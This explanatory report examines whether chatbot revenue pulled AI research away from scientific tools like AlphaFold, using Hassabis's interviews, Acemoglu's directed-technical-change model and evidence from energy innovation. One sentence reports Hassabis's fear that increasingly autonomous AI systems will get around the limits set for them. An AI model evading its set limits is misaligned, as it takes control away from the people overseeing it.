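# Does selling chatbots steer AI research away from narrow scientific tools?

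## The claim that chatbots changed what AI labs work on

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a single scientific job, such as predicting the shape of a protein or the path of a storm. Others, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, attempt nearly any task that a person can describe in words. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and chatbots built on these broad models have since become some of the most widely used software in the world. Some AI leaders and economists argue that this commercial success drew research away from single-purpose scientific systems.

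Demis Hassabis has made the argument from inside the industry. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. In August 2025, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's combined AI lab, he told the Guardian that if he had had his way, AI developers would have "left it in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold", as quoted in Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*. In April 2026 the video journalist Cleo Abram read the remark back to him, with a further clause about perhaps having cured cancer, and asked what the turn to consumer products had gained and lost.

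His answer described a different route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The best scientists would have worked together, much as physicists do at CERN, the shared European particle-physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. He told Abram that this might have taken one or two decades longer. Meanwhile, they would have spun off specialised systems to find cures, materials and sources of energy. In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June, he described the same plan, then said "chatbots changed that". So Hassabis still wanted the labs to reach AGI, but later and with more scientific tools made along the way.

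Hassabis also sees gains from the release of chatbots. Progress is faster, and the public can use technology that is, by his estimate to Abram, only three to six months behind what the labs have internally. Society can adjust gradually, whereas a long secret project would have ended in a shock. Millions of users also find faults that in-house testing would miss. But he also sees a commercial race that nobody can easily leave, and some of its harms fall on research. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports him saying in January that labs must now "balance serving with training", because chips used to answer users' questions are unavailable for training new models. Hassabis added that commercial pressure leads labs to withhold findings they would once have published. This is somewhat at odds with the claim that the race speeds everything up,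 and Albergotti suggests that the success of today's products may delay whatever comes after them.

According to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis considers commercial success vital if the company is to keep offering resources like AlphaFold for free. In the Nobel Prize organisation's interview *Demis Hassabis*, he also said that his kind of science needs many expensive computers, which private money can buy. This is a serious objection to his own regret, but it doesn't show that the money had to come from chatbots. Although DeepMind needed a rich parent company to fund its science, it finished AlphaFold 2 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and, as Albergotti notes, spent years under no pressure to add to Google's profits.

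### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids fairly easily, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. For fifty years researchers had tried to compute the shape from the sequence alone. Trying every possible shape is infeasible because an average protein has roughly 10<sup>300</sup> of them, according to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

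AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence within seconds. DeepMind trained it on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades. From these it learned regularities in how chains fold, which leave only a tiny part of the possible shapes to consider. The lab then spent about a year running it on all 200 million known proteins and published the results in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Hassabis says more than three million researchers now use it.

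AlphaFold is a scientific tool, or specialised model, which is an AI system built for one bounded scientific task. It takes a fixed kind of input and produces a fixed kind of output, so nobody can ask it to draft a letter or plan an experiment. Judging from Hassabis and Manyika's conversation, a problem suited to this approach should amount to a search through an enormous space of combinations. There should be enough data to learn the layout of that space, or a simulator that can generate more. There must also be a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the free energy of a folding protein.

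Hassabis thinks many problems pass these tests, and he told the Stanford audience that "there should be 20 AlphaFolds". But the data requirement is hard to meet. Structural biologists had spent decades filling a public archive before DeepMind arrived, and a field without such an archive might have no AlphaFold however much money its researchers had. Hassabis also told Abram that solving a protein's structure is one small part of drug discovery, which takes about ten years on average and fails about nine times in ten.

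Scientific tools and general research also overlap. Hassabis calls AlphaFold a hybrid, specialised to proteins but full of ideas from general-purpose systems, and his team began work on it straight after succeeding at the board game Go in 2016. Some money budgeted for general methods therefore helps produce scientific tools.

### Chatbots and agents

A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with such a model. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, with little supervision. Breadth and agency are separate properties, and there are AI systems with both, only one, or neither, although people often talk as if AI had moved along one line from narrow tools to chatbots to agents.

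| | Responds to a single request | Acts over many steps toward a goal |
|---|---|---|
| One bounded task | AlphaFold, which returns a structure for a sequence | AlphaGo, which plays a whole game of Go in order to win |
| Many tasks | ChatGPT as first released, which replies to whatever a user types | A coding agent on a general-purpose model, which writes, runs and repairs a program |

People tend to forget AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. In the second game it placed a stone where good players conventionally would not, and that stone decided the result a hundred or more moves later. AlphaGo chose every move itself in pursuit of a distant goal, yet it could only play Go. Breadth is a matter of degree, and its successor AlphaZero learned both Go and chess, starting from random play and surpassing the best humans after about 17 rounds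 of training against itself. But AlphaZero still played only games with fixed rules.

A lab that drops protein folding for a question-answering chatbot is building a more general system, but not a more agentic one. Moving on from the chatbot to a coding agent adds agency. Different customers may be paying for each of these shifts, and each carries different dangers.

### From ChatGPT to the agents of 2026

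According to Hassabis, even OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as something of a research experiment, and none of the leading labs expected it to spread as it did. Developers mainly saw the models' flaws, including a tendency to make things up, and underrated how useful the public would find them for summarising and brainstorming. Google went into what Abram calls a "Code Red". In 2023 it put its two AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, under Hassabis. He told Fortune that even Google lacked the computing power for two projects at the frontier, so the company pooled its researchers and machines to build one model, Gemini. When Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI declared its own code red.

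By the spring of 2026 Hassabis was telling Abram that the "agentic era" had begun, with systems able to complete entire tasks on their own. At Stanford he said that agents had become useful in people's ordinary work that year, though he still called it early days. In August Pichai and Hassabis (2026) reported in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. They also announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of the lab to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same month, Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* described the end of the group behind Hassabis's best-known scientific result.

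The order of events fits the claim that chatbots redirected the lab, but it also fits other explanations. Google may have pooled its machines in the 2023 merger because it feared a rival's product. It may also have done so because the most promising line of research had become too expensive to pursue twice, and Hassabis's own explanation is closer to this second reason.

### The wider argument about a single product form

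In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint from one company to the whole field. They argue that AI has converged on one product form. By their account, researchers used to put AI into many specialised systems without a conversational interface, such as AlphaFold, FourCastNet (a weather model) and AmpliGraph (a tool for finding new facts in databases of linked facts). Since ChatGPT, they argue, the industry has concentrated development and deployment on general conversational products, and specialised systems have declined.

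They describe a loop that keeps this going. Capital and talent gather around chatbots, and a few firms hold the chips, energy contracts and cloud distribution that any competitor would need, which makes it harder to enter the market with a different sort of product. As alternatives become harder to get, people use chatbots more, which justifies more investment. They propose task-specific tools, modular components that users can inspect and combine, chatbots that offer several answers instead of one, and public procurement and funding that stop rewarding scale and generality for their own sake. They accept that conversation suits some people very well, including language learners and some disabled users, but they object to its monopoly.

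Ghosh and colleagues support their claim of convergence more with argument than with evidence. They point out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together reached billions of monthly users by late 2025, which shows that chatbots are popular. But they do not count papers, researchers or budgets, so they have not shown that specialised systems declined. The form of a product also does not establish the direction of research, since interfaces could diversify a good deal while the underlying research stayed with general-purpose models. Ghosh and colleagues themselves mention two different interfaces from chatbot companies, Claude Design, in which users edit a generated canvas directly, and Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents that users upload.

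Mass use of chatbots would cause most of the harms in the paper (lost skills, lost entry-level jobs, data centres' use of energy and water) even if no researcher had ever left a scientific project.

### The chain of claims

To get from popular chatbots to a more dangerous world, the argument needs four steps:

1. Chatbots earn money, or investors expect them to.
2. The money moves research toward chatbots and the agents that grow out of them.
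3. The research that moved would otherwise have gone to scientific tools.
4. The move raises the risk from AI.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Ghosh and colleagues note a common worry that spending on chips and data centres is growing faster than the demonstrated lasting value of chatbots. If so, expectations are causing the shift in research that people attribute to sales, and their influence could weaken quickly. The money could also mostly pay for answering users' questions, without changing what researchers study.

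The claim about what researchers would otherwise have worked on is probably the hardest to establish, because it concerns something that did not happen. An engineer who joined a chatbot team in 2023 might have worked on proteins instead, but she might equally have worked on advertising, or not on AI at all. Hassabis mainly fears that people will use AI to do harm and that increasingly autonomous systems will get around the limits set for them. The second fear applies to agents however they were funded, so someone can fully accept it and still doubt that chatbots are to blame.

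Steering research "away" from scientific tools could mean reducing their share of a lab's budget or reducing the total they receive, and the share can fall while the total rises. Suppose a lab spends 40 of its 100 units on scientific tools. Chatbots take off, the budget grows to 1,000 units, and the share for scientific tools drops from 40% to 10%. Those tools now get 100 units, two and a half times what they had. The total rises whenever the budget grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. In this example, the budget grew by a factor of 10 and the share shrank by a factor of 4.

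A rise in total spending on scientific tools doesn't show whether chatbots helped them, because the right comparison is with the same year in a world without chatbots. Suppose the lab would have kept 40% of its budget for scientific tools in that world. If its budget had grown only to 200, the tools would have received 80 units, so chatbots left them better off. If it had grown to 300, they would have received 120, so chatbots left them worse off. The break-even budget is 250, which would have given them the same 100 units they received with chatbots, but nobody can observe what the budget would have been. A lab can also spend more on science while doing less of it if it has to pay more for the same machines, and Albergotti describes AI companies competing for scarce memory chips.

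### Other explanations for the same shift

Some of the leading labs wanted general intelligence long before they had customers. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that DeepMind's 2010 business plan had two steps, solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, and that it puzzled investors. Fortune's interviewer traced OpenAI's origins, years before it had a product, to fear that Google would monopolise the field after buying DeepMind. If the labs were always aiming for general systems, chatbot income may have paid for work that was already under way. That explains the labs' direction well, but it is a weaker explanation for a change in the mix of work, since DeepMind before 2022 was pursuing general intelligence and producing scientific tools along the way, as Hassabis says he wanted to keep doing.

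General methods may also have worked better than anyone expected. Chatbots rest on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers invented. Hassabis had thought that mastering language and abstract concepts would take up to three more breakthroughs, but transformers with some reinforcement learning (training by reward) were enough. At Stanford he called this probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years for him. In his account, the technical surprise came first and turned language models into a product that money and engineering could scale. The same discovery would then have produced both the revenue and the change in research, even if neither caused the other. University researchers have no chatbot to sell, so if they turned to general-purpose models as fast as the companies did, revenue looks less important. This is only a partial check, because students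 and funders watch the market too.

Rivalry between states also adds pressure. Hassabis describes a race between the United States and China as well as between companies. A government that wants to lead in AI has reason to back general systems whether or not consumers will pay for a chatbot.

Another possibility is that the market pressure comes mainly from businesses, which may want automated labour far more than the public wants conversation. Ghosh and colleagues quote an ambition common among AI developers and investors, to build systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and they cite the Indian start-up LimeChat, which promises companies that "once you hire a LimeChat agent, you never have to hire again". Such demand favours systems that finish a job unsupervised, so it would pull research toward agency in particular, and would continue to do so even if consumers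 lost interest in chatbots.

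## How economists model the direction of research

If agents earn more money than scientific tools, researchers have a reason to move from tools to agents. How many would move depends on how easily buyers switch between the two and on how much past progress in a field helps further progress. The theory of directed technical change includes both factors in one model, which explains the direction of research by the profits researchers expect from it.

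### From Hicks to Acemoglu

The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input such as labour is expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists returned to the idea in the 1960s. But they simply assumed a rule for how technology responds to costs, and their results depended heavily on that rule, according to *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023).

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaced the rule with companies that choose their research to make a profit. In *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (Acemoglu, 1998), he modelled what happens when the number of skilled workers rises. The market for the machines they use grows, so companies put more effort into improving those machines. Skilled workers' pay advantage shrinks at first, because there are more of them, and then grows as the better machines arrive.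 He generalised this model in *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) and used it to ask, for example, why the new technologies of the late eighteenth century favoured unskilled workers.

The 2023 paper added a comparison between the research a market produces and the research that would be best for society, with estimates for automation, medicine and energy.

### Two sectors and a fixed number of scientists

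Acemoglu's model has two technologies, such as clean and dirty energy. This report applies it to scientific tools (sector 1) and general-purpose agents (sector 2), a pairing Acemoglu does not use.

The number of scientists is fixed, so anyone who joins one sector has left the other:

S₁ + S₂ = S̄

Scientists invent new products for their sector. The number of products invented so far, N₁ for tools and N₂ for agents, measures how advanced each technology is. The quantity to explain is the ratio n = N₂/N₁, which measures how advanced agents are relative to tools.

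An inventor owns her invention and sells it for more than it costs to make. Her profit is

π = μ × ψ × x

where ψ is the cost of making one more unit, μ is the markup over that cost, and x is the number of units sold. She sells more units when her sector's output fetches a higher price, because her customers then earn more by using her invention. She also sells more when there is more of the specialised labour that works with it. Call this labour L. For scientific tools it might be laboratory biologists who can make use of a predicted protein structure, and for agents it might be office workers who can supervise them.

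Scientists go wherever they earn more. If both sectors have researchers, then both must pay equally, because otherwise people would move:

η₁ × N₁<sup>δ</sup> × π₁ = η₂ × N₂<sup>δ</sup> × π₂

Here η measures how productive research in a sector is, and δ measures path dependence, or how much past progress in a field makes further progress there easier. When δ = 0, past progress gives a field no advantage.

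Because pay is equal across sectors, each sector must earn the same profit per scientist. So if agents bring in three times the profits of scientific tools, three quarters of the scientists will work on agents.

Acemoglu also extends the model over time, so that an inventor collects all the future profits from her invention, discounted for the wait. Expected sales therefore attract researchers too. This fits AI well, since much of the money behind chatbots came from investors before it came from customers.

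### Market size and price

The market for agents can grow because buyers want agents more or because more people are able to work with them. These two kinds of growth affect research differently.

If buyers want more agents at any given price, sales and the price both rise, making agent research more profitable. Scientists move into agent research, agents improve, and their output becomes more plentiful. This brings the price back down until research in the two sectors is equally profitable again. As long as the model has a stable equilibrium, the result is always more agent research than before.

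If more people learn to supervise agents, each invention that improves agents has more potential users, which attracts research. This is the market size effect. But those people also produce more with agents, so the price of what they make falls, and research into agents becomes less profitable. This is the price effect, which draws research toward technologies whose output is scarce and therefore expensive.

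The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is stronger. It measures how easily one technology's inputs can replace the other's. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra output from agents sells without a large fall in price, so the market size effect is stronger. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, the price falls steeply, and research moves toward scientific tools instead.

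Acemoglu's formula for the technology ratio, leaving out markups and the cost of raw materials, comes to

n = constant × D<sup>1/(1−δσ)</sup> × (L₂/L₁)<sup>(σ−1)/(1−δσ)</sup>

where D is the demand for agents' output relative to tools' output at given prices. As long as δσ is below 1, the exponent on D is positive whatever σ is. The exponent on L₂/L₁ changes sign at σ = 1. With δ at 0.23, doubling each of them multiplies relative agent technology as follows.

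| What doubles | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Substitutes (σ = 1.69) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative demand for agents | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Relative supply of people who work with agents | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Drug discovery shows how agents and scientific tools might be complements. An agent that proposes thousands of candidate molecules increases the need for a tool that predicts how each one binds to a protein. More and cheaper agents therefore make the tool more valuable, unless the agents can make these predictions themselves, in which case the two are substitutes.

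The success of ChatGPT looks mostly like a rise in demand. The model therefore supports the direction of Hassabis's complaint, whether agents and tools are substitutes or complements, and the disagreement should be about the size of the effect. But D is relative demand, so if excitement about AI raised drug companies' demand for scientific tools by the same proportion as it raised everyone else's demand for chatbots, D did not change and the mix of research should not have changed either.

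### Lock-in

Falling prices keep scientists from all moving to one sector. Path dependence draws them into the same sector, because each scientist produces more inventions in the sector that is ahead. Falling prices keep research spread across sectors as long as δσ is below 1. If δσ is above 1, research ends up in a single sector.

Acemoglu proves this in the *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* by supposing that every scientist works in sector 2 and asking whether one of them would gain by moving to sector 1. She would invent very little there, because she would have no one else's work to build on, but the sector's output is so scarce that anything she did invent would sell at an enormous price. If δσ is below 1, the high price outweighs her low productivity, so she moves and others follow; if it is above 1, she stays. The same reasoning applies with the sectors swapped, so everyone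 could equally well end up in sector 1.

In the dynamic version of the model, the starting point determines which sector comes to dominate. If the ratio of agent technology to scientific-tool technology starts above a tipping point, progress in scientific tools eventually stops. A temporary boom in chatbot sales could therefore have a permanent effect, because it might push the ratio past the tipping point, and researchers would then keep working on agents even after sales collapsed. When δσ is below 1, however, the ratio returns to its old level once demand does.

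Acemoglu estimates σ at 1.69 for automation, so lock-in would require a δ above 0.59. He estimates δ at 0.23, well below that threshold. But if general-purpose agents came to do nearly everything that scientific tools do, σ would be much higher. At σ = 5, a δ above 0.2 would be enough for lock-in.

When δσ is above 1, society also does best with all its scientists in one sector, but the market may concentrate them in the wrong one.

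### The best direction and the market's direction

Scientists in the model care about the profit from an invention, whereas society cares about its full value, including any externality, a harm or benefit to others that the market price leaves out. To measure the gap, Acemoglu imagines a planner who wants the greatest possible welfare and can assign scientists to sectors, but cannot change prices or tax harmful products. He compares the planner's technology ratio with the market's:

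best ratio ÷ market ratio = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1+μ₂)/(1+μ₁) × (1−τ₂)/(1−τ₁)]<sup>σ/(1−δσ)</sup>

A result of 1 means the market's direction of research is right, and a result of 0.5 means sector 2 is twice as far ahead of sector 1 as it should be. The terms in μ compare markups. They use μ/(1+μ), the share of the price that is profit, because a sector that keeps more of each dollar as profit attracts more research than its value to buyers justifies. The terms in τ compare externalities, and τ is positive for harm and negative for benefit.

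The exponent makes small distortions larger. If τ₂ is 0.07 and nothing else differs, the expression in brackets is 0.93. With the automation estimates, the exponent is about 2.8, and raising 0.93 to that power gives 0.82. The wrong prices do more harm when researchers can be drawn more easily from one technology to another.

Scientific tools that labs give away are an extreme case in this model, because an inventor who charges no markup earns no profit. The model therefore implies that nobody would have built AlphaFold's free database. DeepMind did build it, so something other than direct profit guided at least part of its research.

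### Acemoglu's three calibrations

Acemoglu reused data from three earlier studies to estimate σ and δ, then added figures for markups and externalities. The table gives his main estimates, which use five-year periods. Sector 2 is the technology he suspects the market favours.

| | Automation | Health | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector 1 | Technology that helps workers | Prevention | Clean |
| Sector 2 | Automation | Cure | Dirty |
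| σ | 1.69 | 1.10 | 2.73 |
| δ | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Best ratio ÷ market ratio | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Welfare loss | about 1% | about 6% of health consumption | about 3% |

In each setting he compared new patents or papers in one field with the stock from earlier years. δ would be close to 1 if a field's lead in past work brought it a proportionate lead in new work, and 0 if it brought no lead. He then looked at how research responded to an outside change in what was profitable, and solved the model's formula for σ. He therefore inferred σ by fitting the model to the data, rather than by directly observing buyers switch from one product to another.

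For automation, the outside change was the ageing of the workforce in 66 countries, which makes manual workers scarcer. Countries where ageing was 1% greater shifted their patents toward automation by 1.14% in the long run. The externality (τ₂ = 0.07) comes from workers who lose their jobs to robots and typically earn about 15% less afterwards. Acemoglu also tried halving this wage loss, which raises the ratio to 0.91. Other ways of handling the same patent data lower the ratio to between 0.34 and 0.76.

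Acemoglu had no detailed data on preventive and curative inventions, so he estimated σ and δ for his health figures from medical articles on 279 diseases. But choosing between diseases is different from choosing between prevention and cure. A researcher who would not switch from malaria to diabetes might easily switch from treating diabetes to preventing it. Acemoglu put the markup at 46% for companies on the preventive side and 170% for those on the curative side, such as large drug makers. The second figure is higher than his model permits, because given the share of health spending he assigns to labour, no seller in the model would charge more than about 122% above cost.

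When Acemoglu ignored markups and instead used the health gained per dollar, which is about 60% higher for prevention, the ratio was 0.58. He calls this an even larger distortion, although 0.58 is closer to 1 than 0.43 is. The estimated welfare loss did rise, to 18%.

For energy, he used fuel prices and patents from 3,412 firms in the car industry. He counted only the damage that carbon emissions do within the United States, about $26 per tonne. With worldwide damage, at $185 per tonne, the best ratio falls to roughly zero, so the planner would end nearly all research into fossil-fuel technology.

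Acemoglu calls the exercise "purely suggestive" and says that the figures for externalities and markups are even less certain than those for σ and δ. He also assumes equal markups in automation and energy, partly because there were too few clean-energy firms to measure. The calibrations make it plausible that markets can badly misdirect research, but none of the three ratios is precise enough to apply to another industry.

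### If the market for agents grew tenfold

There seems to be no published estimate of σ or δ for AI research, so anyone who wants numbers has to borrow them from other industries. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) study a similar subject in *The Directions of Technical Change*, but they model which tasks workers hand over to an AI tool, not which tools researchers choose to build. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies Acemoglu's argument about distorted incentives to AI, but only in words.

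Suppose the market for agents grows tenfold relative to the market for scientific tools. With the long-run effect from automation, 1.14, agent technology advances by a factor of 10<sup>1.14</sup>, or about 14, relative to tools. With the medical effect, 0.11, it advances by a factor of 10<sup>0.11</sup>, or about 1.3.

Even the automation figure is very uncertain. Acemoglu's estimate of 1.52 for ten-year periods gives a factor of 33. If we use the five-year estimate and allow only for statistical error in measuring the response to ageing, the factor could be from about 2 to 80.

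The result also depends on what grew tenfold. The effects of 1.14 and 0.11 are responses to ageing and to the burden of disease, and Acemoglu treats both as changes in L₂/L₁, the supply side of the market. Chatbots mainly changed what buyers wanted. Putting a tenfold rise in D into the formula, with the same σ and δ, gives much larger results.

| What grows tenfold | Automation estimates | Medical estimates |
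|---|---|---|
| L₂/L₁, as in Acemoglu's estimates | 14 | 1.3 |
| D, relative demand at given prices | 43 | 12 |

The medical column gives reason to doubt the model. In the model, a tenfold rise in relative demand multiplies relative technology by at least ten, because 1/(1−δσ) is never below 1. Disease should create demand for medicine, yet Acemoglu found that research on a disease rises by only 0.11% when its burden in a country rises by 1%. One explanation is that local illness is a poor measure of what drug companies can sell, since they sell worldwide and many of the sick cannot pay. Another is that the model overstates how readily researchers follow demand, in which case the factors of 43 and 12 are too high for AI as well.

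### Researchers and money are not fixed

Acemoglu's model fixes the number of scientists, so more research on agents means less on scientific tools. He notes that he could easily let the number grow with scientists' income, but he leaves this out. This is a serious omission for AI, because the chatbot boom has brought a lot of money and many new people into the field.

If scientists start out evenly divided between agents and tools, and the profits from agents grow to ten times those from tools, the share working on tools falls from 50% to about 9%. The number working on tools stays the same if the field grows to 5.5 times its original size, but the model predicts only the shares.

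A fixed pool is more realistic over short periods. Training a senior researcher or building a data centre takes years, so work on agents was most likely to take people and machines directly from science in the first years after ChatGPT. Even then, the model treats all scientists as interchangeable, though a specialist in protein chemistry may have little to offer a chatbot team.

### When agents help to build scientific tools

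Some inventions are useful mainly because they make other inventions possible. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out a theory of these inventions, which they called general-purpose technologies. Standard examples include the steam engine and the electric motor. Such a technology spreads to many industries and keeps improving, and each improvement makes research in those industries more productive. The companies that sell it collect only part of the benefit, so they tend to invest too little in it.

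If general-purpose AI is like this, the market may be putting too little research into agents. A negative τ₂ in Acemoglu's formula represents a benefit to others instead of a harm. Changing the automation externality from 0.07 to −0.07 raises the ratio from 0.82 to about 1.2, so the planner would want agents to be a fifth further ahead of scientific tools than the market puts them.

In the dynamic version of the model, progress in each sector also helps research in the other. With δ at 0.23, a 10% advance in agents makes research on scientific tools nearly 4% more productive. But the model assumes this effect is equally strong in both directions, which seems wrong for AI. An agent that writes software can speed up work on a weather or protein model, while a better weather model does little to improve the agent. Scientific tools also use ideas from general research, as AlphaFold did with ideas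 from work on Go.

In *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, Donald (2023) studied clean energy using a model in which knowledge flows between technologies in a network, and he measured the flows with patents. In his model, the size and speed of a shift in research depend on these flows and on how easily buyers substitute one technology for another. A similar study of AI would need to trace how often scientific tools draw on general-purpose research and how often general-purpose research draws on scientific tools.

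How much generative AI helps inventors is still uncertain. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) calls its effect on innovation "a crucial open question". The paper contrasts it with the light bulb, which raised productivity as people adopted it and then stopped adding to growth. General-purpose technologies add to growth for longer, and so do inventions in the method of invention, such as the microscope, which improve research itself. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) still describes the effect on labour productivity as uncertain. If generative AI improves research as the microscope did, a lab that moved people from protein research to agents may have sped up that research in the long run, but if its effect is like the light bulb's, the lab lost the protein research without this later benefit.

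### Prestige and belief

Acemoglu thinks researchers respond to more than profit. A research community may value some breakthroughs more than others because they are more exciting or do more for a scientist's reputation. He suggests AI as an example, where many researchers most admire systems that match human performance. He traces this preference partly to research approaches from the 1950s and 1960s and partly to the influence of dominant companies. He thinks it has led the field to put too much effort into automating work.

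A fad can enter the model as a mistaken belief about η, the productivity of research in each sector. If everyone overestimates how quickly agents will improve, too many scientists will work on them. Acemoglu leaves fads out of his calculations because they are hard to tell apart from good judgement. Researchers who crowd into one method may be following fashion, or they may have noticed that it works. He suspects a bias in AI but lists whether it exists as a question for future research.

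For the case against chatbots, a shift in research toward agents is weak evidence that profits are the cause, because a rise in the prestige of agents would move scientists in the same direction.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts more weight on profit, which it argues increasingly determines what AI researchers work on as talent, data and computing power concentrate in a few firms. The two explanations can overlap, because a company with large profits can buy prestige by hiring famous researchers and giving them computers that no university can afford.

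Acemoglu's complaint about automation also differs somewhat from Hassabis's complaint about chatbots. Acemoglu wants AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. A scientific tool can do either. AlphaFold automates work that structural biologists used to do by hand, but it also gives other biologists structures they would never have had. Acemoglu might prefer a chatbot that helps a nurse understand a test result to a narrow system that replaces the laboratory technician.

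### Too few approaches

Markets may also support too narrow a range of research, even when nobody is following a fad. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) illustrates this with cars. For most of the twentieth century, car makers worked on petrol engines, although many people expected electric cars to have a large market one day. A better petrol engine earned money immediately, whereas a better electric car would earn little until a mass market existed (Kortum, 2012, *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*). By then, a rival would probably have improved on the invention, and patents do not usually require the rival to pay for the ideas it built on.

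Acemoglu illustrates this with one scientist who divides her time between a current technology and an alternative. To add numbers to his example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the alternative will replace the current technology in the next period, and a 50% chance that somebody else will first improve on whatever she invents. Each improvement raises quality by 20%, and her chance of success in a project rises with the square root of the time she gives it. She would maximise her own income by spending about 4% of her time on the alternative, but would maximise the value to society by spending about 11%.

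If the chance of being overtaken rises to 90%, her own best choice drops to 0.2%, while the best choice for society rises slightly to 12%. Rapid progress makes the alternative less attractive to her because she probably won't be the one who profits from it, but slightly more attractive to society because others will build on her work.

This argument fits AI companies better than it fits most industries because they overtake each other within months. It applies most clearly to scientific tools that have no paying customers yet and to AI designs that differ from today's language models. It applies much less to tools for drug discovery, which pharmaceutical companies are already willing to pay for.

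Acemoglu's remedy is a variety of researchers. If some of them have unusual skills or are unusually optimistic about a neglected technology, they will work on it even when it pays less. He mentions that "nerdy" behaviour may benefit society. His later paper treats motives other than profit as a source of distortion, which is compatible with this remedy because enthusiasm concentrates research when researchers share it and spreads research out when their enthusiasms differ. By this reasoning, Google's 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain had a drawback that does not show up in any count of researchers or chips, because two groups that might have pursued different research began to build one model.

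## Evidence from energy and automation

Economists have tested this theory mostly on energy, because fuel prices have swung widely for reasons that have little to do with engineers' work, such as the Arab oil embargo of 1973. The theory predicts that expensive fuel leads to machines that save fuel, and that expensive labour leads to machines that replace workers.

### Air conditioners in the Sears catalogue

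In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), Newell, Jaffe and Stavins collected data on 1,425 room air conditioners, central air conditioners and gas water heaters from the catalogues of the American retailer Sears, some dating back to 1958. For each type of appliance, they estimated how much more it cost to make a model that used less energy, and how this changed over the years. A manufacturer could improve its range by learning to make every model more cheaply, learning to save energy at a smaller extra cost, or offering more of the efficient designs it already knew how to make.

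Energy prices had no clear effect on how fast manufacturers cut costs in general. But a 10% rise in electricity prices lowered the extra cost of saving energy in room air conditioners by about 10%. The evidence for central air conditioners was weaker, and there was no such effect for water heaters. Higher energy prices therefore changed the direction of innovation more than its amount, and only for some products.

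Newell and colleagues also estimated how efficient the models on sale would have been if energy prices had stayed at their low 1973 level. The table covers 1973 to 1993, but the data for central air conditioners end in 1988.

| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
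| Share due to government standards | 24% | no standards yet | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

The shares do not add up to 100% because the effects interact. Prices explain a quarter to a half of the gains, but the estimate for room air conditioners is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The data also come from a single retailer, Sears, and count every model equally regardless of sales. Average efficiency rose when Sears dropped an inefficient model, even without any new invention.

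For prices to change what companies offer, buyers may also need to know what they are paying for. Energy prices had almost no effect on the range of room air conditioners until the government required labels showing how much energy each model used, and a large effect afterwards. But prices strongly affected the range of central air conditioners without any labels, so labels can't be the whole explanation.

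### Patents after the oil crises

Catalogues cover only finished products, while patents show earlier what inventors are working on. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) uses American patents from 1970 to 1994. Popp looked at each energy technology's share of all patent applications, because a raw count would also rise whenever a change in the law made patents more attractive. He measured how useful earlier inventions were by how often later patents cited them.

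Popp found that both high energy prices and useful earlier inventions led to more energy research. His later summary, *Lessons From Patents* (2003), put the long-run effect of a 10% rise in energy prices at about 3.5% more patents, with over half of the effect coming within five years. Inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found that 10% higher energy prices went with 3.4% more green inventions in 18 industrialised countries over 30 years.

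Patenting in most of the technologies Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. He thinks inventors had already used up the best ideas. Later energy patents attracted fewer citations, which supports this explanation, but his price result depends heavily on the citation measure. When he replaced that measure with a simple time trend, higher prices appeared to reduce energy research.

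There are two other reasons for caution. In an earlier draft, Popp (1999) suggested that some of the first inventions after the oil crisis were ideas that companies already had but didn't use until they could sell them. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) also point out in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* that, because Popp used national totals, other changes in the economy at the time of the price rises could distort his estimate.

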